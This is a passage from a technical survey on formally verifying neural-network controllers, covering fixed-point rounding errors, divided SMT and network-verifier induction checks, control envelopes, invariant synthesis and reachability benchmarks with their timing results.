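A safety margin, such as requiring the cart to stay below 0.9, is enough only if the loop corrects its own errors. For example, a controller might hold a car at a set distance, with the deviation e from that distance following e' = 0.8·e + w, where |w| ≤ δ. If |e| is at most 5δ, the next deviation is at most 0.8·5δ + δ = 5δ in size, so a margin of 5δ is enough for unlimited time. The braking cart's network receives only the speed, so the loop doesn't correct position errors, and they add up and eventually exceed any margin.

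### A controller that can back away

*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) describes a robot with the same weakness. It sets its velocity v once per control cycle of length T and must not hit an obstacle at distance p. If it can only move towards the obstacle, choosing v so that p − T·v ≥ 0 is safe in exact arithmetic. But near the obstacle even a tiny error in v can cause a crash, and braking earlier doesn't help, because later errors can still push the robot forward. If the robot can also reverse, it can stay safe by choosing v so that p − T·(v + δ) ≥ 0, where δ bounds the error in v, though this may mean backing away slightly.

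In Teuber and colleagues' example, the controller sets the robot's velocity to v = M − 100/(p + 10), where p is the distance to the obstacle. With M = 10, the robot stands still when it touches the obstacle, which leaves no margin for error. With M = 9.5, the command at p = 0 is −0.5, which moves the robot away. If the sensor then reads 0.25 too far and the executed command is 0.25 too high, the robot computes 9.5 − 100/10.25, about −0.256, and moves at about −0.006, still away from the obstacle. For a control cycle of one second, they prove that the robot stays safe indefinitely with errors of up to 0.25 in both the sensor reading and the command.

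Their method starts from a control envelope, which describes the actions permitted in each state. Someone first proves that any controller within the envelope keeps the system safe for unlimited time. This proof uses differential dynamic logic, which reasons about differential equations directly, so the plant stays continuous. The next step tests whether the envelope permits, in every relevant state, some action that remains safe whatever error follows it. The title refers to this test, which they set up as a game in which a good demon picks the action and a bad angel picks the error. Finally, a network verifier checks that the network's own choices remain safe under every error within the bound.

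Testing the envelope is useful because a failed proof about the network doesn't show why it failed. In a cruise control example, an earlier envelope for exact arithmetic relied on the car braking with exactly its maximum force. That envelope failed the test, and no network could have been verified with it. Teuber and colleagues revised the envelope and then verified the network, which has 256 ReLUs. They also verified a version that chooses among three accelerations, and two networks that advise pilots during encounters with other aircraft.

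| Network | Verification, exact controller | Verification with errors | Word length that met the error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 2 min | 9.3 min | 32 bits |
| Cruise control, three accelerations | 59 s | 1 min | 32 bits |
| Pilot advice, "do not climb" | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 42 bits |
| Pilot advice, "do not descend" | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 42 bits |

Allowing for errors made verification slower but never impractical. When a network chooses its command from a list, even a tiny error near the boundary between two choices can switch the command from no acceleration to full braking, so the proof must show that both choices are safe there.

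These proofs cover a fixed-point controller and a continuous plant for unlimited time, which neither approach provides on its own. They depend on a person supplying a safe envelope. The method is also incomplete, because if the invariant is larger than necessary, the test can fail in a state the system never reaches.

### Choosing the number of bits

If the loop tolerates an error of δ, the controller needs enough fractional bits to keep its rounding error within δ. This error can be bounded layer by layer. If every input to a unit is off by at most e, the weighted sum is off by at most e times the sum of the absolute weights. Rounding the result to f fractional bits adds at most 2⁻ᶠ, and a ReLU never enlarges an error. Suppose a network has three layers, exact weights and inputs, and absolute weights that sum to at most 4 in each unit. The error is then at most 2⁻ᶠ after the first layer,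 5·2⁻ᶠ after the second and 21·2⁻ᶠ after the third. Keeping this bound within 0.001 requires 15 fractional bits.

Such a bound assumes that all errors push in the same direction, so it is often far too high. In the first cruise control example, the acceleration could be off by as much as 1.0, yet Daisy, the tool that generated the code, needed 32 bits to guarantee even that. Most of these bits probably only compensate for the loose estimate.

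*Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks* (Lohar, Jeangoudoux and colleagues, 2023) treats the choice of bit widths as an optimisation problem. Its tool, Aster, first computes the range of every intermediate value with interval arithmetic and reserves enough integer bits to rule out overflow. It then looks for the least resource-intensive assignment of fractional bits that keeps the output error below a target. The format can vary between layers.

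For a 500-neuron controller that steers a unicycle model, with a target error of 0.001, Aster assigned words of 24 to 27 bits in 50 seconds, and the resulting circuit needs 27 clock cycles per command. Daisy took 2 hours 46 minutes, and its circuit needs 178 cycles. On the three largest networks, Daisy timed out after five hours, while Aster finished all three, the largest of which has 44,545 parameters. Teuber and colleagues nevertheless chose Daisy, because Aster supports at most 32 bits and its range estimates become too imprecise for deeper networks.

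Aster guarantees the accuracy of each command, but not the safety of the loop. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems under Precision Errors*, Harikishan (2024) therefore first proves the loop safe with an assumed error, then uses Aster to generate code that stays within that error. Of 12 benchmarks, 7 were proved safe over a fixed horizon with an error of 0.001, and 8 with an error of 0.00001. A more precise controller made no difference for most of the benchmarks that failed, so the cause lay in the loop itself or in the analysis.

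### Keeping the controller bit-exact

A disturbance bound discards the pattern of the rounding errors, and a proof may need that pattern. The alternative is to describe the rounding exactly and still leave the plant continuous. Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, show how to do this with linear inequalities. To round a value v down to a whole number n, they require

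v − c ≤ n ≤ v,

where c is a constant slightly below 1. For v = 13.75 and c = 0.75, n must lie between 13 and 13.75, so it is 13. The constant must be at least as large as the largest fraction that can occur, or some values would have no rounded version.

They wrote these constraints for quantised networks alone, but nothing prevents the plant's real variables from appearing in the same formula. For the braking cart with a truncating sensor and y ≥ 0, let m be the measured speed and n the command, both in eighths:

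m ≤ 8y < m + 1, 2n ≤ m < 2n + 2, x' = x + y, y' = y − n/8.

Here m and n are integers, while x and y are real. SMT solvers can decide formulas that mix integer and real linear arithmetic, and bounded model checking on this formula would find the collision at step 4. Replacing m with m + 1 in the second pair of inequalities makes the formula round halves up, and the run from 0.49 is then a solution.

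The encoding needs at least one integer variable for every rounding, on top of the two cases for every ReLU. On networks without a plant, it was still about ten times as fast as bit-vector solvers in most cases. However, Mistry and colleagues used the optimisation program Gurobi, which calculates in floating point, so finding no violation isn't a strict proof that none exists. An exact SMT solver would accept the same constraints but would probably take longer.

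A hardware model checker can't use real variables, but it can enclose the plant's position between two fixed-point numbers by always rounding the lower one down and the upper one up. For the object that drifts by 0.001 per step, the upper bound with eight fractional bits rises by 1/256 each step and reaches the wall after 256 steps. This is a false alarm, since the object actually takes 1,000 steps, but the enclosure can't produce a false proof. With 16 fractional bits, the upper bound rises by 66/65,536 each step and reaches the wall after 993 steps. ReachECO, the method for controllers built from lookup tables, also combines an exact circuit with an enclosure of the continuous motion.

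This combination is older for conventional controllers. *Automated formal synthesis of provably safe digital controllers for continuous plants* presents a program that designs controllers for plants with linear differential equations and accounts precisely for the controller's finite-precision arithmetic. The program proposes a controller that stabilises the plant, then uses bounded model checking to look for an initial state from which the loop becomes unsafe. If it finds one, it uses that state to design a better controller. These controllers are far simpler than neural networks, so the results are little evidence of how the approach would scale to them.

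### How exact verdicts fare on floating-point code

Many controllers run in floating point, where the spacing between numbers depends on their size. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) presents 912 verification problems in C, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. For the single functions, Manino, Farias and colleagues tested mathematical properties on every possible 32-bit input. In floating point, 16 of 58 properties of functions such as the exponential and the sine fail, as do 13 of 57 properties of activation functions.

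SoftSign, the function x/(1 + |x|), never decreases over the reals. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, its value falls from 0.9375 at 15 to about 0.93749994 at 15.00000286. Adding 1 to the second input gives a denominator just above 16, where representable numbers are twice as far apart as they are just below it, and the denominator rounds up enough to lower the quotient. A verifier that bounds SoftSign on an interval by evaluating the two endpoints would therefore be wrong by a tiny amount.

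Such differences rarely change the verdict on trained networks. Manino and colleagues took 208 problems for which verifiers using real arithmetic had found violations, and replayed the violating inputs on C versions of the networks. For two of the problems, no recorded input reproduced the violation. They had no comparable way to check proofs of safety, which are the verdicts that matter most here.

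Current tools aren't ready to verify the C code itself, which would be the obvious solution. Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers with 15 minutes of processor time per problem. On average, the tools returned a correct verdict on 11% of the problems, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest. CBMC, which was used to check CERN's cooling-tower controller, returned 371 correct verdicts and 121 wrong ones, all false alarms. ESBMC returned 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones. Of 296 problems about networks trained for control tasks such as balancing a pole and docking a spacecraft, CBMC solved 80 and the other seven tools solved none.

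Some of the wrong answers came from the tools' assumptions about library functions such as the exponential. When Manino and colleagues supplied code for these functions, almost all of CBMC's wrong answers on the affected problems disappeared. Other wrong answers came from bugs, such as a faulty implementation of k-induction that caused up to 295 wrong answers in older versions of ESBMC. This bug went unnoticed until an earlier edition of the benchmark exposed it.

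Jia and Rinard (2020) had already shown, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, that an attacker can exploit the gap between real and floating-point arithmetic. They attacked MIPVerify, a verifier that relies on Gurobi. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify could only just certify that no small change would alter the network's answer, then searched for a small change that altered it, making random adjustments of at most 0.0000002 per pixel at each step. They tried 64 images on five implementations of the same network operations and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. They warn against verifying a slightly stricter property as a fix, because without a proven bound on the error nobody knows how much stricter it must be.

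Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid a switch inside a network. One of its neurons computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 1 in exact or double-precision arithmetic but 0 in single precision, where 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. In a digit classifier, the switch lowered accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11% when the network ran at the precision the attacker chose. Other switches depend on the order of additions, which can change with the processor or with the number of inputs processed together. All eight verifiers in the study missed the precision switch and the hardest of the order switches.

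Ordinary training wouldn't produce such a neuron, so these attacks matter mainly when a controller comes from an untrusted supplier. They also show that a proof has to specify how the deployed code does its arithmetic. According to Szász and colleagues, propagating bounds through a network is reliable if the analysis uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding as that code. A control computer that runs one fixed program can meet this condition more easily than a graphics processor. Fixed-point arithmetic makes it even easier, because integer additions give the same result in any order as long as nothing overflows.

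## Dividing the induction proof between an SMT solver and a neural network verifier

The hardest part of an inductive proof is showing that no step leads out of the invariant, because the formula for a step contains both the network and the plant. SMT solvers handle the plant's arithmetic well but are slow on trained networks. Network verifiers are fast on networks but accept only simple conditions on their inputs and outputs. Several research groups have therefore split the check between the two kinds of tool.

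### A maze with a rectangular invariant

Zhou and Tripakis tried this on an object that moves around a flat maze. The network reads the object's position (x, y) and outputs two numbers (a, b), and each step moves the object by a tenth of that output:

x' = x + 0.1·a, y' = y + 0.1·b.

The object starts with x between 0.3 and 0.4 and y between 0.6 and 0.7. It should reach a target near the upper right corner without leaving the safe region, where x lies between 0.22 and 0.98 and y between 0.54 and 0.98. Zhou and Tripakis proposed a slightly smaller rectangle as the invariant, with x between 0.25 and 0.95 and y between 0.55 and 0.95. This rectangle contains the starting states and lies inside the safe region. The remaining step is to show that from every point in the rectangle, the network's next move ends inside it.

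Nine ReLU networks were trained for this task, each with two hidden layers of 32 to 1,024 units. Nine more were trained for a noisy version, in which an unpredictable factor between 0.5 and 1 scales every move.

The baseline gave the whole induction formula to the SMT solver Z3. Z3 took 52 seconds for the smallest network and 20 minutes for layers of 56 units, and it exceeded the one-hour limit from 64 units on. These times are perhaps the best available indication of how a general SMT solver would perform on a single IC3/PDR query about a trained controller. A wait of 52 seconds is acceptable for one query, but IC3/PDR makes a very large number of them.

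Zhou and Tripakis also tried giving the whole formula to network verifiers, but those verifiers could not add a network's input to its output, which x + 0.1·a requires, or represent a plant with several possible next states.

### The bridge predicate

Their solution is to introduce an intermediate condition, the bridge predicate, which describes what the network may command in each state. Two smaller checks then replace the large one:

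Inv ∧ Network ⟹ Bridge,

Bridge ∧ Plant ⟹ Inv'.

The network verifier checks the line with the network, and Z3 checks the line with the plant. If both lines hold, no step from a state inside the invariant leads outside it.

The bridge has to record which output belongs to which state. Zhou and Tripakis illustrate this with a counter that should run from 0 to 3 and start again. The network outputs 1 at 3, which resets the counter, and −1 everywhere else, which adds one. A bridge that lists only the possible outputs, 1 and −1, allows −1 at 3, which would move the counter to 4.

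The program finds a suitable bridge by dividing the invariant into boxes:

1. Start with a single box, the whole candidate invariant.
2. Use the network verifier to compute bounds on the command over the box.
3. Use Z3 to check whether any state in the box, combined with any command within these bounds, can lead out of the invariant. If not, the box is finished.
4. Otherwise, check whether every such combination leads out. If so, the candidate is not inductive, and the search ends.
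5. Otherwise, cut the box in half along each dimension and return to step 2 with each part.

The finished boxes and their bounds connect the neural network verifier to the SMT solver. The check on the network needs no separate proof because the verifier's bounds already cover every command the network can output.

Suppose the verifier finds that a lies between −1 and 1 over the whole rectangle. Z3 then combines x = 0.95 with a = 1 and gets x' = 1.05, which is outside the rectangle. After the first split, the left-hand boxes extend only to x = 0.6, so a step of 0.1 to the right stays inside. Only the boxes near an edge need tighter bounds, so the program can leave most of the interior in large boxes.

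The table gives the running times in seconds.

| Network | Z3 alone | Z3 alone, noisy plant | Divided check | Divided check, noisy plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×32 | 51.59 | 39.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| 2×40 | 113.69 | 296.61 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 2×48 | 410.14 | 3,002.20 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| 2×56 | 1,203.76 | over 1 hour | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 2×64 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| 2×128 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 2.21 (refuted) | 1.43 |
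| 2×256 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 1.68 | 1.18 |
| 2×512 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 3.04 | 2.30 |
| 2×1024 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 1.94 | 5.23 |

The divided check took at most 5.23 seconds. Its running time depends less on the size of the network than on the number of splits. The smallest network needed 12 splits, which left 37 finished boxes, and the slowest case needed 102 splits, which left 307.

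For the network with two layers of 128 units, the program found a box from which every move leaves the rectangle. This refutes the candidate invariant but does not mean the loop is unsafe, because the object may never enter that box, and the safe region extends slightly beyond the rectangle. NNV and JuliaReach, two tools that compute reachable states, both showed that this loop stays safe for at least 50 steps. But NNV could not confirm 50 safe steps for the networks with 40 and 512 units per layer, because its estimate of the reachable states was too coarse. The inductive proof shows that the loops with these two networks stay safe for unlimited time.

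### Where boxes are not enough

The maze is an easy plant because it has only two state variables and the object has no momentum, so the network can turn it around at once. Halving a box along every dimension produces four boxes in two dimensions but 64 in six, which is more than the smallest maze network needed for its entire proof.

Momentum is a more basic problem. Suppose a vehicle's state consists of its position and speed, and a box allows some positive speed. Unless that speed is very low, a vehicle moving right at the box's right edge will leave the box in the next step even if it brakes. A single box therefore rarely works as an invariant for a vehicle, though a staircase of many boxes may.

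No finite number of boxes works for the braking example. If a box contains two states that the cart reaches, it also contains the later position combined with the earlier speed. For example, the cart reaches (0.5, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.125), so a box around both contains (0.75, 0.25), from which the cart touches the wall in the next step. The same happens for any two states on the cart's path, so each box can contain only one of the path's infinitely many states.

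Supplying the known invariant, x < 1 and x + 2y ≤ 1, would not help this program either. On a piece where the speed lies between l and l + w, the network's braking lies between l/2 and (l + w)/2. Z3 can combine the highest speed with the weakest braking, which gives x' + 2y' = 1 + w for a state where x + 2y = 1. This exceeds 1 however small w is, so the program would keep splitting forever. Zhou and Tripakis acknowledge that their program may not terminate, though it did in all their tests. A bridge that expressed the command as a function of the state, here −0.5·y, would complete the proof without any splits. Bound propagation already computes such linear relations internally.

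Z3 uses exact arithmetic, but AutoLIRPA, the verifier that computes the bounds, runs on a graphics processor in floating point. Rounding errors in AutoLIRPA could therefore invalidate a proof.

### A safe envelope as the bridge

A person can also write the bridge. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) use a control envelope as the bridge and call their method VerSAILLE. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, a later paper on controllers with rounding errors, also uses a control envelope this way.

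Their main example is a car following another car that drives at constant speed. Let p be the gap between them, v the rate at which the gap changes, which is negative while the car closes in, and a the acceleration of the gap, which the network commands. If full braking gives a = B, the invariant is

p > 0 and p ≥ v²/(2B).

The gap is then always long enough for the car to avoid a collision by braking fully. The envelope always allows full braking. It allows any other acceleration only if the gap would still be long enough after the control period T:

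p + T·v + T²·a/2 > (v + T·a)²/(2B).

For example, with B = 5 m/s² and T = 0.1 seconds, a car closing in at 8 m/s needs a gap of at least 6.4 metres. If the gap is 10 metres, the car may coast, because 9.2 metres would remain after one period. If it is 7 metres, coasting would leave 6.2 metres, so the car has to brake, though not with full force.

If the gap stops shrinking and starts to grow between two samples, its smallest value, p − v²/(2a), must also be positive.

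KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover for differential dynamic logic, can then prove the envelope safe for unlimited time and continuous motion. The proof also allows the controller to react at irregular intervals, as long as no interval exceeds T. A technique called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that relates the state to the permitted commands. The only remaining task is to show that the network always obeys that formula:

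Inv(state) ⟹ Allowed(state, network(state)).

This condition doesn't include the plant, because the theorem prover has already handled the plant. An engineer who retrains the network has to repeat only this last check.

### Polynomial conditions on a piecewise-linear network

The condition for the car contains the square of v + T·a, and a is the network's output. Network verifiers accept only linear conditions, usually in the form of one input region with a list of unsafe outputs. Teuber and colleagues bridge this gap with a procedure they call Mosaic:

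1. Replace each polynomial with piecewise-linear bounds, computed by OVERT.
2. Divide the input space into regions along the resulting linear conditions, and collect all the unsafe outputs for each region in a single query.
3. Pass each query to the network verifier nnenum.
4. If nnenum finds a violation, take the region of inputs that share its activation pattern. The network is linear there, so substituting its formula leaves a polynomial condition on the inputs alone. Z3 then decides whether the region contains a real violation or only an artefact of the bounds.

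The last step makes the method complete for ReLU networks, so given enough time, it always determines whether the network obeys the envelope. This doesn't conflict with the undecidability of closed-loop safety, because the invariant is already known and the check covers only a single pass through the network.

Substitution also makes the polynomial problems much smaller. For the car, Z3 handles only p and v, whereas a direct encoding has a variable for every ReLU.

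Grouping the unsafe outputs by input region is just as important. In the aircraft benchmark, where a network chooses among nine pieces of advice, listing every combination of linear conditions could produce up to 39 trillion cases, but Mosaic needed only about 19,000 queries.

### Cruise control and collision avoidance

Teuber and colleagues implemented the procedure in a tool named N³V. It found that a cruise control network with four layers of 64 units gave unsafe commands for about 3% of its inputs. They retrained the network, starting about 13% of the runs in the regions where it had failed. N³V then proved the new network safe except at gaps below 0.08 combined with low relative speeds, where a backup controller could brake. The simulated car is not very realistic, since it can brake at about ten times the acceleration of gravity if the model uses metres and seconds.

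They also gave the same condition to six general solvers, with a limit of 12 hours.

| Tool | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| N³V | violation found in 87 s | proved in 124 s |
| Z3 | "unknown" after 510 s | "unknown" after 1,793 s |
| Z3++ | "unknown" after 2,550 s | "unknown" after 2,269 s |
| cvc5, dReal, MathSAT | out of time | out of time |
| Mathematica | out of memory | out of memory |

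MathSAT's result is particularly relevant to model checking because nuXmv uses MathSAT as its solver. Teuber and colleagues included MathSAT because it uses incremental linearization. If it can't solve one query with 256 ReLUs and a few squares in 12 hours, nuXmv has little chance of finding an invariant for a loop that contains this network.

The larger test uses networks that advise pilots to climb or descend, with one 270-ReLU network for each possible previous piece of advice. The envelope and the invariant came from an earlier proof about the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X. The analysis covers intruders in level flight, relative heights of up to 8,000 feet, and between 6 and 40 seconds until the aircraft meet. It excludes the "clear of conflict" message.

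| Previous advice | Result | Time | Regions with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | none |
| Descend at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 |
| Climb at least 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 |
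| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 |

In one violation, the pilot is already climbing when the network reverses its advice and recommends a descent, and a near collision follows six seconds later. The proof for "do not climb" needed the exact check with Z3 because the piecewise-linear bounds alone produced false alarms. When the intruder was also climbing or descending, a partial search found violations even for the two networks that the table lists as safe.

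Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. The airship flew 30,000 steps without a crash, but N³V found unsafe behaviour in large parts of the input space. The crashes require a sequence of gusts that hardly ever occurs when a simulator draws gusts at random.

### The highway study

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) applied VerSAILLE to a case study set by others. A network drives a car along a single lane and chooses at each moment whether to brake, coast or accelerate. The car in front may accelerate or brake at any time, and the controlled car can't always brake with full force. The team proved an envelope safe under these conditions, and KeYmaera X checks the main safety proof for driving behind another car in about 15 seconds.

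The supplied networks didn't match the written specification. Their "brake" action lowers a target speed by 5, so a car at speed 10 with a target of 20 responds to "brake" by accelerating to 15. The team therefore trained its own network. In 3.6 hours, N³V found 14,917 regions with violations. Simulations that started from these regions produced 538 crashes, or 3,593 when the car in front made an emergency stop.

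Prebet and colleagues blame the training simulator, in which other cars rarely brake hard. They then trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 units, and added emergency stops to the training. This network completed 1,000 simulated runs behind a braking car without a crash. N³V still found 11,059 regions with violations, and simulations again confirmed thousands of crashes.

Some of these crashes occurred even when the car braked as hard as it could, although the safety proof rules out such crashes. The simulator's use of Euler's method caused them, and they disappeared with smaller time steps.

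The envelope was still useful because the car can enforce it while driving. A monitor checks every command against the envelope and brakes if the command is not allowed. Behind a braking car, the first network crashed in 99.6% of 1,000 runs without the monitor and in none with it. The monitored car has an unbounded safety guarantee as long as real traffic behaves as the model assumes, but this does not show that the network itself is safe.

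The guarantee for an unmonitored network also depends on two programs. KeYmaera X checks the proof about the plant but has to accept the network verifier's answer without checking it. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on automated drug delivery, identifies the link between verifiers and proof assistants as a central challenge.

### Finding the invariant automatically

Zhou and Tripakis supplied the invariant by hand, and VerSAILLE requires an envelope, a proof and usually an invariant. Tools can construct some envelopes, but a realistic plant still requires an expert. Recent methods search for the invariant automatically, given an existing controller.

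Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, consider a regulator who receives a finished controller from its manufacturer. Their method treats the controller network and the plant over one control period as a single large network that α,β-CROWN can analyse. To prove that a box is invariant, α,β-CROWN only has to show that every state in the box leads to a state in the box one period later.

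Boxes are rarely invariant for nonlinear loops, so the method first trains an invertible neural network to map the state space into new coordinates in which a chosen box appears invariant. α,β-CROWN then checks whether the box is invariant in those coordinates. If the proof succeeds, the inverse mapping turns the box into a curved invariant set in the original state space.

A change of coordinates also solves the problem with the braking example. Let u = x + 2y and keep the speed y as the other coordinate. While the cart rolls forward, each step leaves u unchanged and halves y, so the box with u between 0 and 1 and y above 0 and at most 0.5 is invariant. It contains only safe states because x = u − 2y is less than 1. In the original coordinates, no finite number of boxes is enough.

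Song and colleagues found a proven invariant set for each of their 45 test systems, while a baseline adapted from a related method found none. To prove safety, an invariant set must also contain all the initial states and exclude the unsafe ones. The method lets a person choose roughly where the centre of the set lies, but that alone doesn't guarantee either condition. α,β-CROWN could probably test whether the initial states lie inside the set, since mapping them into the new coordinates takes only one more pass through a network.

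*Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2025) starts from a second network trained to separate safe states from unsafe ones. Such networks often improve safety in practice without being correct everywhere. The paper's algorithm applies to loops in which the controller and the plant together form a ReLU network. It looks for a part of the state space where the second network's separation gives an invariant. Any set it returns is a valid invariant, but it may return none.

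A language model can also propose the invariant. In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song et al., 2026), a model writes a certificate, such as a Lyapunov function, as an ordinary formula. SMT solvers then try to prove each condition within 30 seconds. If they time out or give an inconclusive answer, a second agent attempts a proof in the proof assistant Lean. Counterexamples and failed proofs go back to the model, which proposes a new formula. This procedure settled 81 of 105 problems (77%), compared with 60% for a single attempt without feedback. SMT solvers alone would have left 22 of the 81 certificates unproved. Lean was useful, for instance, for a condition with a cosine over an unbounded range, which dReal can't handle.

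The controllers in these problems are also short formulas, which a Lean proof can manipulate. It could hardly do the same with a neural network that has thousands of trained weights. For a neural controller, the language model could propose only the invariant or an envelope, and a verifier could check the network.

| Method | A person supplies | The program finds | Model of time |
|---|---|---|---|
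| Zhou and Tripakis | invariant made of boxes | bridge between network and plant | discrete steps |
| Teuber and colleagues | envelope and a proof about the plant | whether the network obeys the envelope, and where it doesn't | continuous |
| Vaisi and colleagues | trained barrier function | invariant set, if the search succeeds | discrete steps |
| Song and colleagues | preferred centre of the set | coordinates and an invariant set | discrete steps |
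| Cao and colleagues | plant and safety requirement | certificate and, if needed, a controller that is a formula | discrete or continuous |

### The divided check inside IC3/PDR

Unlike IC3/PDR, none of these methods builds an invariant piece by piece from failed proofs. IC3/PDR lacks a solver for neural controllers, and the divided check could serve as one. IC3/PDR queries have the same form as the induction check for the maze, so the same program could answer them by bounding the network on boxes and using Z3 to handle the plant.

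If a proof needed 10,000 queries, each taking as long as the induction check for the smallest maze network, Z3 alone would take about six days and the divided check about two hours.

The divided check would also be useful when it refutes a candidate invariant, because it returns a box of states that all leave the invariant. IC3/PDR could block this box next, which is much better than blocking a single point.

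If the verifier can't decide, IC3/PDR can leave the region unblocked. The proof attempt might then fail, but it would not produce an incorrect proof. A reported violation would need a separate check, such as replaying the run with exact arithmetic.

The main gap is that network verifiers usually provide neither an interpolant nor a list of the assumptions that a proof used. IC3/PDR needs one or the other when a query succeeds, so that it can block a larger region than the one it checked. The algorithm could instead enlarge the blocked box one side at a time and repeat the query after each change, but with six state variables a box has twelve sides, and every attempt requires another run of the verifier. Blocking boxes also cannot complete the proof for the braking cart, which needs the sloping boundary x + 2y ≤ 1.

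Bound propagation produces sloping inequalities, which might help build better clauses. For the cart, though, they would probably lead to the same endless series of regions as before, unless another method were used to guess its limit.

Research on planning comes closest to filling the gap. Policy predicate abstraction groups states by yes-or-no predicates, as IC3ia does. It builds a graph of the abstract steps that the network's decisions allow and searches the graph for an unsafe path. According to *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, the method sends its queries about these steps to the network verifier Marabou. If an unsafe path is spurious, the method adds predicates and tries again. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann extend it to systems with random outcomes.

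A path can be spurious because the network would have chosen a different action in one of its states. Vinzent (2023) uses SMT reasoning to find which state variables determined that choice, regardless of the others' values. The new predicates then concern only the variables that determined the choice. IC3/PDR needs much the same information to enlarge a blocked region by dropping every variable that doesn't matter. In a controller with continuous output, however, almost every input usually affects the command a little, so IC3/PDR would have to determine which variables matter enough to change the outcome of the step.

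No published version of IC3/PDR seems to use a network verifier in this way. A first experiment could use the maze, where the verifier and the plant model already work together and a suitable invariant is known for most of the networks.

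## Reachable sets as a rival route to unbounded proofs

Reachability tools start from the initial states and compute, for each control period in turn, a set containing every state the loop can be in. IC3/PDR instead works backward from unsafe states, and the divided checks mostly start from a proposed invariant. Reachability tools enclose the plant's continuous motion directly, and researchers run them on trained controllers every year. Their proofs normally cover only a fixed time horizon, but under one condition they extend to unlimited time.

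### Propagating a set through the loop

For a sampled controller, each control period takes four steps:

1. Start with a set that contains all possible states at the sampling instant.
2. Compute a set that contains every command the network can give in those states.
3. Enclose the plant's motion while these commands hold, and check that the enclosure contains no unsafe state.
4. Use the enclosure at the end of the period as the starting set for the next one.

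Each set is usually slightly too large, and the analysis of the next period has to start from the extra states too. Suppose the cart in the braking example starts at position 0 with a speed between 0.4 and 0.5. Like iSAT3, an analysis that stores only a range for each variable (a box) treats speed and braking as independent.

| Step | Speed, computed with boxes | Position, computed with boxes | True position |
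|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.15 to 0.3 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.225 | 0.55 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.75 |
| 3 | −0.1125 to 0.225 | 0.55 to 1.025 | 0.7 to 0.875 |

After three steps the box reaches past the wall, although no cart in the starting set ever touches it.

A zonotope avoids this error. It consists of a centre plus several fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. Here the starting speed is 0.45 + 0.05e, with e between −1 and 1, and the network brakes by 0.225 + 0.025e. Both expressions contain the same e, so subtracting the second from the first gives the exact new speed, 0.225 + 0.025e.

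The result is exact because the ReLU stays active. If its input z could lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the zonotope would have to represent the output as 0.5z + 0.25 plus a new, independent error of up to 0.25. These errors add up over units and periods. A nonlinear plant adds more errors. Many tools describe its motion with a Taylor model, which is a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that bounds the error. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces reduces all these errors, but each piece needs its own analysis.

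### The 2026 competition

Sasaki and colleagues report a comparison of four tools. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can represent curved sets because their factors may be multiplied together. CROWN-Reach combines the linear bounds used in α,β-CROWN with Taylor models of the plant. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. The fourth tool, immrax, constructs a larger system, and a single run of it bounds all runs of the original loop. None of the four is an SMT-based infinite-state model checker, and all 12 benchmarks have a fixed horizon of at most 40 seconds.

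The table gives the time each tool needed for a proof. It leaves out immrax, which analyses a different loop, and the pilot-advice benchmark, which the tools simplified.

| Benchmark | State variables | Horizon (control periods) | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s (20) | 4.1 s | 0.6 s | 4.1 s |
| Cart with rotating weight, ReLU controller | 4 | 20 s (20) | 9.0 s | 2.9 s | 65.6 s |
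| Car steering to a goal | 4 | 10 s (50) | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | 1 s (20) | not proved | 67 s | 825 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 6 s (30) | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 6 s (30) | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s (500) | 227 s, smaller starting set | not proved | not proved |
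| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s (40) | not proved | not proved | not proved |
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s (50) | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
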